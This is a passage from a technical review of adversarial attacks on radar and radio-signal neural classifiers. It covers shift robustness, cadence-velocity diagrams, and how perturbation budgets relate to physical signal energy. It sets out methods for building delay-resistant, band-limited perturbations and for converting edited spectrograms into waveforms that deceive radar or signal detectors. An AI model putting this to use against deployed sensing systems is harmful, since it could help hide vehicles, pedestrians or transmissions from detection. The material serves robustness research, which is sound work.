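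Model A classified one recording of a person picking up an object as "sitting down" after shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 steps. Czerkawski and colleagues suspect that the network had learned features tied to particular positions. These shifts are four steps apart, which suggests an additional cause. Many CNNs keep only every second position after a layer, so two such layers in a row sample the input at every fourth column. A movement can then fall on or between the sampled columns, depending on when it starts.

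Training with shifted recordings raised Model A's worst-case accuracy to 0.84 and its ordinary accuracy to 0.91. The smaller Model B did worse on both tests after the same training, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to learn the extra variation.

Shifts along the velocity axis had much stronger effects than time shifts. Czerkawski and colleagues moved the spectrogram up or down by as many as ten Doppler cells, wrapping whatever left one edge round to the other, and measured how much the score for each activity varied. For walking, the variance in Model A was 0.34 over the time shifts and 40.58 over the Doppler shifts. For falling, the corresponding variances in Model B were 3.89 and 140.64. Only the scores for drinking and picking up an object stayed fairly stable.

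When Czerkawski and colleagues shifted the recording of someone picking up an object, both networks became very confident that the person was walking. Whether this counts as an error depends on how one defines the activity. With one chirp per millisecond, 128 Doppler cells spanning the full measurable range are about 0.2 m/s apart, so a shift of ten cells corresponds to about 2 m/s. The shifted recording therefore shows a person who bends down while gliding along at more than walking pace. Czerkawski and colleagues give the opposite example of someone walking on a treadmill, whose limbs move but who has no overall velocity.

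These tests show a problem with perturbation budgets borrowed from images. Shifting a spectrogram by one column changes many cells, some of them by a large amount, but the activity stays the same. Shifting it by ten rows may also change the activity. A norm of the cell-by-cell difference is large in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the harmless shift from the meaningful one.

### Perturbations from the other network

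Czerkawski and colleagues then computed PGD perturbations on one model, the surrogate, and used them to attack the other. The table gives the accuracy under attack of a target network with ordinary training. Each row shows a different way of training the surrogate.

| Training of the surrogate | Model A, attacked from B | Model B, attacked from A |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary | 0.39 | 0.41 |
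| With PGD perturbations | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| With time shifts | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| With both | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With an ordinary surrogate, the attack made each network fail on more than half of the recordings that it had classified correctly before. Transfer between architectures succeeded less often in the gesture experiments, but those attacks had to produce one chosen gesture, while here any of the five wrong activities counted. The higher rate therefore says little about the two kinds of radar data. (Work of 2026 on gait spectrograms takes up the harder, targeted kind of transfer.)

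The most effective surrogates were trained with time shifts. This training makes a network less likely to rely on exact positions, and the features it learns instead may be more common to different networks. Drawing on image research, Czerkawski and colleagues similarly suggest that attacks transfer because adversarial perturbations exploit patterns in the training data more than quirks of one network. Their experiment can't test this fully, because both models were trained on the same recordings. An attacker with recordings of other people would probably be less successful.

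### The cadence-velocity diagram

If exact timing makes a classifier fragile, one remedy is to remove it from the input. The cadence-velocity diagram (CVD) does this with one more Fourier transform, which Yao and colleagues describe as running along the spectrogram's time axis. Each row of the spectrogram shows how strongly something moves at one velocity over time. The transform converts that row into a list of cadences, the frequencies at which the motion repeats. An arm that reaches a certain speed once per second produces a peak at 1 Hz in the row for that speed.

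Let $Y(t,f_D)$ be the complex STFT with $M$ columns. The CVD is

$$C(f_c,f_D)=\Big|\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}Y(t,f_D)\,e^{-j2\pi f_c t/M}\Big|,$$

where $f_c$ is the cadence. If the whole recording starts $\tau$ columns later, and whatever leaves at the end returns at the beginning, every term gains the same factor:

$$\sum_t Y(t-\tau,f_D)\,e^{-j2\pi f_c t/M}=e^{-j2\pi f_c\tau/M}\sum_t Y(t,f_D)\,e^{-j2\pi f_c t/M}.$$

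The factor $e^{-j2\pi f_c\tau/M}$ has magnitude 1, so taking the absolute value removes it, and the shifted recording has the same CVD as the original. A real delay drops some columns and brings in new ones, so the invariance is only approximate. Taking the absolute value also discards the relative timing of the rows. Each row could shift by a different amount without changing the CVD, so the diagram no longer shows whether fast limb movements came before or after the slow movement of the torso.

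On this dataset the loss did little harm. With CVD input, Model A reached an accuracy of 0.88 and Model B 0.85, close to their results with spectrograms. Under the worst time shift they kept 0.85 and 0.86, as the derivation leads one to expect. (The second figure can exceed the unshifted one because the shifted inputs went through the extra resampling.)

Accuracy under PGD also rose, from 0.00 to 0.58 for Model A and 0.27 for Model B. Adding PGD perturbations to the training data raised it further, to 0.81 and 0.80, whereas the same training had achieved only 0.20 and 0.40 with spectrograms. Perturbations barely transferred between the CVD networks, and models with ordinary training kept an accuracy between 0.77 and 0.85 against perturbations from the other network. Czerkawski and colleagues conclude that CVD networks are naturally more immune to adversarial examples.

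Whether this follows depends on where the attacker made the changes. If PGD altered the spectrogram by up to 0.1 and the software then computed the CVD, the attacker had the same limit against both kinds of network, and the comparison is fair. If PGD altered the finished CVD by up to 0.1, the two limits apply to different quantities. Neither version of the paper specifies which. The 2024 version mentions the limit only once, in its description of the spectrogram tests.

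The transform in the formula above adds up 128 columns without dividing, so it multiplies the root-mean-square value of each row by $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11. A limit of 0.1 on the CVD would then be about 11 times tighter relative to the data, and the apparent robustness might come entirely from that tighter limit.

Other scalings would have the opposite effect. In their work on the coherence loss, Czerkawski, Ilioudis and colleagues divide the CVD by the sum of its cells. With 16,384 cells, the average value is then 0.00006, so an attacker who could change each cell by 0.1 would overwhelm the input. The accuracy of 0.58 makes that combination very unlikely, but it doesn't show which of the others was used. The robustness to time shifts is better supported because it doesn't depend on a budget. The robustness to PGD is plausible but needs to be tested again with the changes confined to the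 spectrogram.

Even on the more favourable interpretation, the protection is uneven. Model B lost more than two thirds of its accuracy, and the transform itself does not explain why Model B is so much weaker than Model A.

### What ordinary disturbances do to the same classifiers

In their corruption study, Zhou and colleagues tested the CVD against unoptimised disturbances. They chose these partly because they considered data-level adversarial attacks hard to carry out through a real radar's processing chain. They used the Glasgow recordings and a second set, made with a 77 GHz radar, of people in water floating, struggling or swimming in one of three styles.

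They applied nine kinds of disturbance. Three act on velocity: stretching the Doppler axis, shuffling neighbouring Doppler cells and lowering the Doppler resolution. Four act on time: stretching the time axis, dropping frames, changing the time resolution and blanking out a period. The last two raise the background or add Gaussian noise. For each disturbance $i$ they computed a corruption error over several levels of severity $l$,

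$$\mathrm{CE}_i=\frac{\sum_l(1-\mathrm{Acc}_{i,l})}{\sum_l(1-\mathrm{Acc}^{\mathrm{base}}_{i,l})},$$

where the baseline is ResNet-18, a common image-recognition CNN, with spectrogram input. A value of 2 means twice as many errors as the baseline. The table shows the same network with CVD input.

| Disturbance | Indoors | In water |
|---|---|---|
| Raised background | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.49 | 1.06 |
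| Stretched Doppler axis | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Shuffled Doppler cells | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Lower Doppler resolution | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Stretched time axis | 1.62 | 3.31 |
| Dropped frames | 2.05 | 2.72 |
| Changed time resolution | 1.87 | 2.60 |
| Blanked period | 1.43 | 1.12 |
| Mean | 1.30 | 1.71 |

Indoors, using the CVD makes the network considerably more robust to a raised background and added noise, but less robust to almost everything that distorts the movement. The CVD is unaffected by when a movement starts but very sensitive to its tempo. If a person moves twice as fast, every cadence doubles and every peak moves to a new place in the diagram.

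The CVD also lowered accuracy on undisturbed data, from 95.8 to 93.5 percent indoors and from 88.7 to 78.5 percent in water. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger loss in water to the short excerpts, which often contain only part of a swimming stroke and so lack a complete rhythm for the transform to measure. They report marginal gains from the CVD indoors, but its accuracy and mean corruption error there are both worse than the baseline's.

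This result counts against treating the CVD as generally robust. A designer who adopts it to resist attacks may get a classifier that fails more often when someone walks at an unusual pace or the sensor loses a few frames. The result does not refute Czerkawski and colleagues, however, because none of the nine disturbances is a plain time shift, the one change that the CVD should ignore, and none is a gradient-based attack. The two papers may also use different versions of the CVD, since Zhou and colleagues call their transform reversible, which would be true only if they kept the phase that Czerkawski and colleagues discard.

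Zhou and colleagues made heat maps of the cells that influenced each answer and found that ResNet-18 relied heavily on the background, especially for the recordings in water. It seemed to recognise floating by how much of the picture was background. An $\ell_\infty$ attack may change every cell, including the empty ones, so it can influence such a network without altering the person's echo. Zhou and colleagues also found that training on PGD perturbations lowered the mean corruption error to 0.73 indoors and 0.78 in water, but reduced accuracy by one to two percentage points.

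Zhou and colleagues used three measures to set the severity of the disturbances. For stretching, they used the limits of what is physically possible, such as walking speeds of 1.0 to 1.6 m/s. For shuffling and missing pieces, they used the structural similarity index from image processing, and for noise, the signal-to-noise ratio. Their stronger stretching settings appear to exceed the physical limits, since they change the length of the time axis by factors from 0.5 to 1.7. Still, the approach gives different changes to a spectrogram the different limits they need, which a single norm can't do.

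### A perturbation that arrives late

Shifting the recording moves the signal away from its usual position in the network's input. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) studied the complementary case, in which the perturbation moves relative to a fixed signal.

Guesmi and Alouani used an ultra-wideband (UWB) radar, which sends pulses lasting a few nanoseconds with energy spread from 3 to 4 GHz. The shape of the returning pulse depends on the object's material, geometry and size. Each input is a single echo of 660 samples taken at 7.69 GHz, so it covers 86 nanoseconds, or about 13 m of range. Over three months they recorded cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus. They trained a small CNN of about 90,000 parameters on 800 echoes. It made two errors on the 294 test echoes, an accuracy of 99.31 percent.

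Guesmi and Alouani have a hostile transmitter in mind, but their attacks add the perturbation numerically to the recorded echo. The table gives the success rates when perturbation and echo are perfectly aligned. They define success as one minus accuracy, so the two errors the network made before the attack also count as successes.

| Attack on individual echoes | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
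|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| PGD | 50% | 87% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

| Universal perturbation | ε = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built with FGSM | 69% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Built with PGD | 57% | 60% | 70% | 82% | 92% |

A universal perturbation needs a much larger budget than an attack on individual echoes. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where attacks on individual echoes almost always succeed, the universal perturbation fails on about a third of echoes or more.

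PGD should do at least as well as FGSM with the same budget, because it can take the same step and then improve on it. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it fooled the network on about 41 fewer echoes, so something is wrong with the PGD results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats this kind of result as a frequent sign of an incorrect attack, and suggests a smaller step size if the loss does not fall steadily. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says another likely cause is that the iterative search is stuck at a local optimum. Steps too small to use up the budget would have the same effect. Whatever the cause, the PGD figures are lower bounds on how often the network can be fooled, and a well-tuned attack would probably need an even smaller $\varepsilon$.

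Guesmi and Alouani then delayed the perturbation by a random amount. PGD's success rate at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ dropped from 87 percent to 1 percent, about the error rate without an attack. At larger budgets, the success rate fell by at least 61 percent. The universal perturbation became 36 percent less effective at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

The arithmetic that makes random noise harmless accounts for this too. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at sample $i$. An aligned FGSM perturbation raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, a sum of positive terms. After a delay of $k$ samples the sum becomes

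$$\sum_i \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i-k})\,g_i.$$

If the signs at positions $k$ samples apart are unrelated, the delay makes about half of the terms negative. For 660 samples of equal influence, the typical effect is then $\sqrt{660}\approx 26$ times smaller than without the delay, about the same as that of random noise of equal amplitude.

Guesmi and Alouani say that even a minor delay is enough. If their random delays ranged over the whole echo, as they do in the training procedure described below, most were large, so the results don't fully establish this. But the radar's frequencies make it plausible. A 3.5 GHz wave advances by 164 degrees, almost half a cycle, between samples. To the extent that the perturbation oscillates at such frequencies, a delay of one sample, 0.13 nanoseconds, nearly reverses it.

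A defence cannot rely on this weakness with every radio classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a network that identifies which of 11 modulation schemes a communication signal uses. They collected the gradients of many inputs and used the direction most common to them as a universal perturbation. They limited its power relative to the signal's, a kind of limit that radar researchers later adopted. Randomly shifted copies of the perturbation did nearly as much damage as the original, even when they had computed it on a different network.

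The difference probably comes from the data. A stretch of modulated signal can begin anywhere in a message, so the classifier has to recognise the pattern at any position. A radar echo begins with the transmitted pulse, so each sample corresponds to a fixed distance. A network trained on such echoes can treat each position differently, and a perturbation fitted to those positions fails when it is shifted.

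### Building the delay into the attack

An attacker can prepare for an unknown delay by optimising the perturbation over many delays at once. In the method of Guesmi and Alouani, $\mathrm{shift}(v,k)$ moves the universal perturbation $v$ by $k$ samples and wraps the end round to the beginning, as if it played in a continuous loop. The aim is that

$$f(x+\mathrm{shift}(v,k))\neq f(x)\quad\text{for most } x \text{ and } k,\qquad \|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

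The procedure repeats four steps over the training echoes:

1. Choose a random delay $k$ and add the shifted perturbation to an echo.
2. Run a gradient attack from there until the additional change fools the network.
3. Move that change back by $k$ samples and add it to $v$.
4. Limit every value of $v$ to the budget again.

Changes that work only at one delay tend to cancel over the repetitions, while those that work at many delays accumulate. Under random delays at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the averaged perturbation had a success rate 30 percent higher than the ordinary universal one. If all these figures are percentage points, the delays reduced the ordinary perturbation's success rate from about 91 to 55 percent, and averaging raised it to about 85.

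This perturbation had a different weakness, because it was not confined to the radar's own frequencies. Guesmi and Alouani filtered out everything outside the band that contains 95 percent of the power of real echoes, which did not lower the network's accuracy on unperturbed data. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the filter made the delay-resistant perturbation 20 percent less effective and the ordinary universal perturbation 34 percent less effective.

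They then put the same filter inside the attack, between steps 3 and 4, so that the perturbation could develop only within the permitted band. This attack succeeded in 84 percent of cases at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ despite random delays and the defender's filter. That is close to the success rate that averaging over delays had achieved with no filter. Filtering a finished perturbation makes the defence look better than it is, because it removes energy that the attacker could have used inside the band. Limiting the values after filtering can still return a little energy outside the band.

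The final restriction is on duration. To make the transmission harder to notice, Guesmi and Alouani let the perturbation occupy only part of the echo, from 30 to 600 of its 660 samples. This limits how many values may change, in addition to the limit on how much each may change. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, cutting the length from 600 samples to 50 lowered the average magnitude of the perturbation's spectrum by a factor of 3.9 and its peak by a factor of 8. Shorter perturbations also fooled the network less often.

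Gaussian noise of the same magnitude served as a baseline to check that the optimisation mattered. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and a length of 600 samples, the optimised perturbation succeeded in 54 percent of cases and the noise in 17 percent. The network makes under 1 percent errors on clean echoes, so part of the success at 0.02 and above comes from adding any disturbance of that strength.

Restrictions on a perturbation can reduce its success rate much more than they did here. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested universal perturbations on networks that recognise activities from how people disturb Wi-Fi signals. The perturbations had a tenth of the signal's power. Requiring them to be physically realistic reduced the average success rate from 59.1 to 30.3 percent on one dataset and from 72.3 to 20.5 percent on another. The results varied widely between networks, with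 standard deviations of 11 to 27 percentage points.

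## 2023–2024: From limits on pixels to limits on signals

The budgets in these experiments were limits on array values, such as 0.1 for the real or imaginary part of a spectrogram cell or 0.002 for a sample of an echo. The radar power that such a number represents depends on how the researchers scaled the array. In 2023 one group turned perturbed spectrograms back into waveforms, and in 2024 another tried to limit the energy of those waveforms. Their work, along with some arithmetic that applies to any dense radar input, helps researchers decide how to define a budget for radar data.

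### The same budget on two scales

Suppose that a greyscale picture of a range-Doppler map covers 80 dB, from white for the strongest cell down to black for anything at least 80 dB weaker. An attack may change each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 grey steps, a limit familiar from work on photographs. On this picture the limit amounts to

$$\frac{16}{255}\cdot 80\ \text{dB}\approx 5.0\ \text{dB},\qquad 10^{5.0/10}\approx 3.2.$$

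The attacker can roughly triple the power in any cell or cut it to a third.

If the network instead receives linear amplitudes, divided by the amplitude of the strongest cell, the same 16/255 limit allows an empty cell to rise to about 0.063. This is only 24 dB below the peak, since $20\log_{10}0.063\approx-24$. If the floor was at −80 dB, the cell has gained 56 dB, a 400,000-fold increase in power. The strongest cell can fall only from 1 to 0.937, a loss of 0.6 dB.

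The difference in total power is just as large. In an almost empty map of 250 by 512 cells, raising every empty cell as far as the budget allows adds about 500 times the strongest cell's power if the map uses a linear scale, but 0.3 percent of that cell's power if it uses a decibel scale.

| Budget | Greyscale covering 40 dB | Greyscale covering 80 dB | Empty cell on linear amplitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
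| 8/255 | ±1.3 dB | ±2.5 dB | rises to −30 dB |
| 10/255 | ±1.6 dB | ±3.1 dB | rises to −28 dB |
| 16/255 | ±2.5 dB | ±5.0 dB | rises to −24 dB |
| 32/255 | ±5.0 dB | ±10.0 dB | rises to −18 dB |

If the software stretches each picture between its own minimum and maximum, as Chelouche and colleagues did, the number of decibels per grey step also varies between recordings.

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, used spectrograms with a scale of 80 dB and a main budget of 16/255. With the image network ResNet50 as the surrogate, the average success rate rose from 28.0 percent at a budget of 8/255 to 54.1 percent at 32/255. The spectrograms are in colour, so these budgets don't convert to decibels as they would on a greyscale, where they would be 2.5 and 10 dB.

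A colour map assigns one colour to each power level. The valid colours form a curve through the cube of all possible red, green and blue values, and an attack that changes the three channels independently moves pixels off this curve. With a limit of 10 steps per channel, a pixel can take up to $21^3 = 9{,}261$ colours. A colour map with 256 entries contains at most 256 of these, and the rest do not correspond to any power level. The same problem arises when software copies a greyscale picture into three channels and the attack changes them separately. A defender could replace each pixel with the nearest valid colour, which would remove the part of the perturbation that relies on invalid colours.

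### Which edits correspond to a signal

An attacker who edits the radar samples, or transmits into the scene, can produce only those maps that result from some signal. For a complex range-Doppler map this is hardly a restriction. With $N$ complex samples per chirp and $M$ chirps, the two Fourier transforms turn the $NM$ samples into $NM$ complex cells, and the step is reversible. Any edit $\Delta X$ to the map therefore corresponds to exactly one change $\delta$ in the beat signal. By Parseval's theorem, their energies are proportional:

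$$\sum_{k,l}|\Delta X[k,l]|^2 = NM\sum_{n,m}|\delta[n,m]|^2.$$

Many networks receive only the magnitudes, so the attacker is free to choose the phases. Changing a cell's magnitude by $t$ takes the least energy, $t^2$, when the phase stays the same, because changing the phase too would move the complex value further. For linear magnitudes, an $\ell_2$ limit is therefore already a limit on the energy of the added signal, but an $\ell_\infty$ limit is not, nor is any limit on decibel values.

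Two common processing steps complicate this. Software often multiplies the samples by a window that fades towards both ends, to keep strong echoes from leaking into distant cells. Parseval's theorem then applies to the faded signal, so an edit to a single cell requires a beat signal that grows towards the ends to compensate. Software may also append zeros to the samples to get a finer grid. The map then has more cells than the signal has samples, so most edits correspond to no signal.

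Spectrograms usually have this second problem in a severe form, because their windows overlap. Take a signal of three samples, 1, 2 and 3, and two windows that cover the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3). The Fourier transform of a pair consists of its sum and its difference:

$$(1,2)\to(3,-1),\qquad (2,3)\to(5,-1).$$

If an attacker raises the first value from 3 to 4, the first window implies the samples 1.5 and 2.5, while the second still implies 2 and 3. The middle sample can't be both 2.5 and 2, so no signal has this transform. The usual inverse averages the two, giving 2.25. Transforming the resulting signal gives (3.75, −0.75) and (5.25, −0.75). The attacker meant to change one value by 1, but changed it by 0.75 and each of the other three by 0.25.

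The edit loses a quarter of its energy because three samples determine four values. In general, when an edited complex STFT is converted back to a signal, a random edit keeps on average a share of its energy equal to the number of samples divided by the number of cells. Yang and Yang compute each spectrogram from 368 complex samples. They use 0.1-second windows that overlap by 90 percent and a transform with 1,024 frequencies, so each spectrogram has more than 80,000 cells. Less than half a percent of a random edit's energy would remain. An adversarial edit is not random and may keep more, but an attack on the picture does not ensure this.

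Discarding the phase does not remove the restriction. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, write the STFT as a matrix. In their example, the STFT turns 6,000 samples into a spectrogram of 129 by 94 cells, or 12,126 magnitudes. The spectrograms of actual signals therefore have at most 6,000 degrees of freedom in a 12,126-dimensional space, so a freely chosen edit will almost certainly produce a spectrogram that doesn't match any actual signal.

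Lowering a cell is harder than raising one for anyone who can only add a signal. The added signal has to cancel part of the echo, so it must arrive with the opposite phase. If its amplitude is $r$ times that of the echo and its phase is wrong by an angle $\varphi$, the cell's power changes by the factor

$$1+r^2-2r\cos\varphi.$$

A reduction of 5 dB requires $r = 0.44$ and an exact phase. A phase error of 77 degrees eliminates the reduction, and a larger error raises the power. With a 77 GHz radar, an object causes that error by moving only 0.4 mm. An intruder who edits complex data can read the phase directly, and one who edits the finished picture doesn't need it.

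### From an edited picture to a waveform

*Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) attacks receivers that intercept a radar's transmissions and identify the type of pulse. The attacker operates the radar and wants to disguise its pulses. The simulated data contain three types of pulse: Barker codes, which switch the phase of the wave; Costas codes, which hop between frequencies; and linear chirps. The receiver computes an STFT, turns the magnitudes into a picture using the parula colour map, and passes the picture to an image-recognition network.

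Their image attack changes each pixel by at most 10 steps. To help the perturbation transfer, it carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps and randomly transforms the picture at each step. The result is only a picture, and recovering a waveform would require the phase, which the picture doesn't contain. Ma and colleagues therefore devised a second attack, called STDS, that edits the complex STFT values:

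1. Compute the STFT of the pulse and separate its real and imaginary parts.
2. Turn them into a colour picture and classify it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the real and imaginary parts, passing it back through the colour map.
4. Change both parts in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat from step 2.
5. Apply the inverse STFT to obtain the new waveform, and subtract the original to obtain the perturbation.

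This attack creates no impossible colours, since each picture comes from complex values through the colour map. But it changes the real and imaginary parts freely, so values from overlapping windows may contradict each other, as in the three-sample example. The inverse STFT averages out these contradictions, so the picture a receiver computes from the resulting signal would differ slightly from the one that fooled the network. Ma and colleagues do not specify which of the two pictures their success rates refer to.

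STDS succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of cases on the network that supplied the gradient. Ma and colleagues also computed perturbations on five larger networks, used them against four lightweight ones, and reported an average success rate above 60 percent for both attacks. Over the 20 pairs of networks, the image attack averages 63 percent and STDS 59 percent.

These averages may overstate how well the perturbations transfer to other networks. Nine of the 20 rates for STDS are exactly 67 percent, and six of the rates for the image attack are 66.67 percent. With three equally common classes, a network that assigned every picture to one class would be wrong two thirds of the time. Some networks may have done this because the perturbations pushed the pictures far from the training data. Even plain FGSM reached 66.67 percent against MobileNet v2, a lightweight network, for two of the five surrogates.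 Ma and colleagues report no control with random noise, which would show whether the effect requires an optimised perturbation.

Perturbations also transferred unevenly between similar networks. STDS perturbations computed on VGG11 fooled VGG13 in 82 percent of cases, but those computed on VGG19 fooled the three smaller VGG networks in only 8 to 17 percent.

Only the step size and the number of steps limit the size of the waveform that STDS produces. Ma and colleagues report an average $\ell_2$ change of 2.286 for the pictures. They chose this measure because the colour map is nonlinear and individual pixel changes lose their physical meaning. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of pixels and their range of values. They leave a time-domain limit and tests on real data to future work.

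### Limiting the energy of the waveform

*Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an energy limit in a related setting, the detection of communication signals. A receiver monitors a wide band of radio frequencies, and YOLOv5, an object detector developed for photographs, draws a box around each transmission in the spectrogram. To make the detector miss as many transmissions as possible, the attack uses the gradient to lower its confidence that any box contains a signal. The attack changes only the spectrogram's magnitudes, then restores the original phases and applies the inverse STFT to convert the result back into a signal.

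Let $\beta$ be the change in the magnitudes, $\delta$ the resulting change in the waveform and $N$ the window length. Li and colleagues give the inequality

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{3}{N}}\,\|\beta\|_2.$$

A limit on the spectrogram would then also limit the energy of the waveform. But the proof wrongly assumes that when several vectors are added, the products between different vectors sum to at most twice the sum of the squares. Four vectors of length 1 that point the same way are a counterexample, because their products sum to 12, while twice the sum of their squares is 8.

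Parseval's theorem provides a correct version. The inverse transform of each window has $1/N$ of the energy of its column in the spectrogram. If up to $P$ windows cover each sample and no window value exceeds 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{P}{N}}\,\|\beta\|_2.$$

Li and colleagues use windows of 2,048 samples that overlap by only 48, so $P=2$ and their constant of 3 is large enough for their inequality to hold. With so little overlap, nearly every edit to the spectrogram corresponds to a signal. With the 90 percent overlap common for micro-Doppler spectrograms, $P$ would be about 10 and the inequality could fail.

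Their measurements violate the inequality even with little overlap. If the magnitudes change by 2 percent in the $\ell_2$ norm, the inequality allows the waveform to change by at most $\sqrt{3}\cdot2\approx3.5$ percent, but PGD changed it by 9.7 percent on average. With a limit of 10 percent on the magnitudes, the inequality allows the waveform to change by at most 17 percent, but the average change was 52 percent.

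Conversion errors explain only part of the difference, since an unperturbed recording changes by 4.7 percent when converted to a spectrogram and back. Another likely cause is that the proof's formula for the inverse adds up the windowed pieces without correcting for the window, whereas a working inverse has to divide by the window's strength, which is close to zero near the window's ends. It would also matter if the limit applied to the decibel picture that the detector receives, because 2 percent of a decibel value is not 2 percent of a magnitude.

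The measured waveforms, not the inequality, therefore support the energy limit. Energy grows with the square of the norm, so the average change of 9.7 percent corresponds to 0.9 percent of the signal's energy, and the largest change, 17.5 percent, corresponds to 3.1 percent. Li and colleagues describe this as an energy ratio below 3 percent. These figures apply to PGD with the 2 percent limit. For the fast gradient method (FGM), which steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, the largest change contained 6.1 percent of the signal's energy.

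The table shows how the perturbations affected the detector. Recall is the share of transmissions it finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two across confidence thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Change to the spectrogram | mAP | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.781 | 0.811 |
| Random noise, 2% | 0.820 | 0.783 | 0.818 |
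| FGM, 1% | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.636 |
| PGD, 1% | 0.701 | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| FGM, 2% | 0.545 | 0.539 | 0.519 |
| PGD, 2% | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.507 |

At the 2 percent limit, PGD lowered mAP by 28.1 percentage points, about a third of its original value. Random noise had no harmful effect, and even noise of 10 percent left mAP at 0.816. At the 1 percent limit, PGD did less damage than FGM. This suggests, as Guesmi and Alouani's experiment did, that a better-tuned PGD attack would do more damage.

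Both studies concern a receiver that picks up someone else's transmissions, not a radar that processes its own echoes. In Ma and colleagues' scenario, the attacker even controls the transmitter. A radar compares each echo with the signal it sent. A foreign signal that doesn't follow the radar's chirps spreads over many cells after the mixer, so it may affect the map quite differently from a perturbation in a recorded transmission.

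### The case for and against five budgets

A limit on pixel values is simple to apply and makes attacks from image research easy to reuse. It also suits an intruder who edits the finished image, because the edited image doesn't have to be one that a radar echo could produce. But the same limit can allow a change of 5 dB or 56 dB. The original reason for the limit, that people overlook small changes to a photograph, is also weak for radar because a car's radar data usually go straight to a computer.

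A limit in decibels per cell removes the ambiguity of scale and allows the same relative change for a nearby car and a distant one. In cells that contain only noise, 5 dB is also a natural amount of variation, since the power of Gaussian noise in a single cell varies between measurements with a standard deviation of 5.6 dB.

However, a limit on each cell does not account for the combined effect of changing many cells. If an attack raises 10,000 noise cells by 5 dB each, it also raises their average level by 5 dB, when that average normally varies by only about 0.05 dB. In strong cells, 5 dB is a large change. Raising every cell of a complex map by 5 dB without altering its phase increases each amplitude by 78 percent. The perturbation then has $0.78^2$, or 61 percent, of the signal's energy, compared with about 1 percent on average in Li and colleagues' experiment.

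The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) limits the energy directly:

$$\mathrm{PSR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i|\delta_i|^2}{\sum_i|x_i|^2}\ \text{dB}.$$

Sadeghi and Larsson introduced the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) for radio signals and considered the $\ell_2$ norm a natural choice there because it measures power. PSR relates to the power a transmitter would have to send, and by Parseval's theorem it has the same value for the samples and for an unwindowed complex range-Doppler map. In *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023), perturbed and original spectrograms look almost identical, so PSR serves as an objective measure of the difference.

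An attack can enforce this limit while optimising the waveform itself, which avoids contradictory spectrograms. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) does this by passing the gradient back through the spectrogram to the radio samples. It limits the perturbation's average power to one tenth of the drone signal's.

An energy ratio depends mostly on the strongest reflector, so it can allow perturbations much stronger than a weak object's echo. Suppose a car's echo is 40 dB stronger than a pedestrian's. A perturbation 20 dB below the total signal then has 100 times the energy of the pedestrian's echo, enough to hide it or create a convincing false one. For scenes with several objects, the ratio should compare the perturbation with the echo under attack, or at least with the cells around it.

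One can also compare the perturbation with the noise. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of Sadeghi and Larsson follows from the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\mathrm{PNR}=\mathrm{PSR}+\mathrm{SNR}\quad\text{(all in dB)}.$$

They call a perturbation nearly imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. At that level, their white-box attack caused errors on every input. The standard makes sense for radar because noise is always present and a receiver can't easily detect anything weaker. But whether a perturbation meets it depends on where in the processing one measures the perturbation's strength. The two Fourier transforms add the samples of a steady echo in phase, while noise adds at random. With 250 by 512 complex samples, this raises the echo's power relative to the noise by a factor of 128,000, or 51 dB. A perturbation 40 dB below the noise in the samples can therefore be 11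 dB above it in one cell of the map.

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, criticise fixed norms as lacking physical meaning and propose two measures that take the processing into account. They attack networks that identify which kind of jamming a radar is receiving. A matched filter, which compares the received signal with the transmitted pulse, produces the output $y$ without the perturbation and $y'$ with it. Let $\Omega$ be the part of the output away from the main peak. The measures are the loss in the peak and the rise of the noise floor:

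$$\Delta P_{\text{peak}}=10\log_{10}\frac{\max_n|y[n]|^2}{\max_n|y'[n]|^2},\qquad
\Delta P_{\text{noise}}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{n\in\Omega}|y'[n]|^2}{\sum_{n\in\Omega}|y[n]|^2}.$$

An example from Xing and colleagues shows why such measures are useful. They limit the change in each value to 0.05 on data scaled from −1 to 1, and expect this to hide the perturbation in the noise floor. After the matched filter, the peak was unchanged, but the average power of the noise floor had risen by 5.8 dB, to 3.8 times its original level, so the perturbation was not hidden.

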